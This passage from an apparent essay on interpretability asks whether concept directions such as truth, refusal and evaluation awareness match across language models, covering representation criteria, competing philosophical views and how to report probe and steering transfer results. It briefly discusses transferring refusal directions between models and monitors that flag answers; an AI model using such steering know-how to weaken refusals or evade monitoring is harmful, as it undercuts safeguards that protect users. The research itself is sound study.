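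Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can adjust the hidden state until probes classify the word as a noun, without changing their other predictions. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original state had misrepresented the word.

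Shared errors can help determine which property two matching directions represent. Suppose the "truth" directions in two models both give a high score to a popular misconception. The score may be a mistaken measure of truth or an accurate measure of common opinion. A researcher can lower the score in each model and then ask the model what most people believe. If only one model's answer gets worse, that model was probably using its direction for common opinion, and the two directions are different features.

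Harding also distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the pattern of activations, from its content, the property it represents. Two models can represent the same content with very different vehicles. Equal relations and blind maps provide evidence about vehicles, while misrepresentation tests provide evidence about content.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and philosophers disagree about them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close equivalents of the information and use criteria but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It also objects to making representation relative to a task in a general account. This relativity is useful for matching directions, though, because a model might use its truth direction to answer multiple-choice questions but not to write stories, and a claim about two models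 can specify the task.

### Realists, functionalists and sceptics

Realists expect capable models to arrive at a common set of features because they learn about the same world. Murphy and Brostow point out that Huh and colleagues linked their Platonic Representation Hypothesis to convergent realism in the philosophy of science, roughly the view that successful theories approach the truth. For realists, a failed match often means the measurement was poor.

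Yamins and Nayebi give this position some mathematical support. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with as few units as possible, a linear match at the last layer forces linear matches at all earlier layers. They also define a task's difficulty at a layer as the number of units it needs there. If two networks match linearly at adjacent layers of 800 units, and the task needs 600 units at the earlier one, at least 75% of that layer's units must correspond one to one. But language models are unlikely to be minimal, since compression methods such as SliceGPT can shrink them while keeping most of their performance. The model-specific dimensions that Wang and colleagues found for sycophancy also suggest that realism is true of the main features at most.

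For functionalists, two directions count as the same feature if they play the same role. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies Harding's criteria to a network that judges whether two things stand in the same relation, and cites Daniel Dennett's view that the content of an internal state depends on its function in the system. Functionalists can accept the elephant-shaped representations because the network performs its task whatever shape they have.

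Functionalists have difficulty deciding how finely to describe a role. If "makes the model refuse" is enough, unrelated directions will count as the same. If a role includes the effect on every word in every context, two models with different outputs may never share one. Functionalists can choose a level of detail in between, but the choice depends on what someone wants to know, so it does not give a single answer to whether two directions are the same.

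Sceptics hold that a concept direction is largely a product of the method that extracted it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the assumptions behind common methods, including that a concept is a linear direction, stays the same across contexts and sits in a single layer. The survey adds that a feature may not have a single representation. If so, A's direction may have no single correct counterpart in B.

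Sceptics have good evidence for some concepts, such as evaluation awareness, where the wording of the contrast largely determined the direction, but they have more trouble explaining refusal. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between models using maps fitted on ordinary questions. The transferred directions had about half the effect of native ones, while random directions had almost none. It is unclear why a direction would change another model's behaviour if it were only an artefact of extraction in the first. Sceptics can still question whether these directions represent refusal, since a direction for some other property that distinguishes harmful requests might transfer equally well.

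### Stating a graded claim

Researchers can report most of what they know without deciding between these positions. They need to specify the role they tested (detection or steering), the layers, the data and the tolerance. For Llama and Gemma, such a claim could read as follows:

A map fitted on Wikipedia sentences transfers the truthfulness probe from layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B to layer 21 of Gemma-3-12B. On answers to TruthfulQA questions, the transferred probe keeps 89% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC, which meets the 80% threshold set in advance. The steering direction, transferred between the same layers, recovers 44% of the native effect and does not meet the threshold.

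The result might differ for another layer or dataset, or if the directions were transferred from Gemma to Llama instead. A complete report would also include results for a random direction and for a related concept, such as confidence. If Llama's confidence probe detected true answers in Gemma equally well, the 89% result would not show that the two models share a feature specific to truthfulness.

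The tolerance should depend on the purpose. For a monitor that flags answers for people to check, keeping 89% of the native performance may be enough. A claim that the two models share a feature needs a higher standard, including tests on texts where truth does not coincide with the properties that usually accompany it. Extending either result to a third model requires a new test, because the errors can add up.
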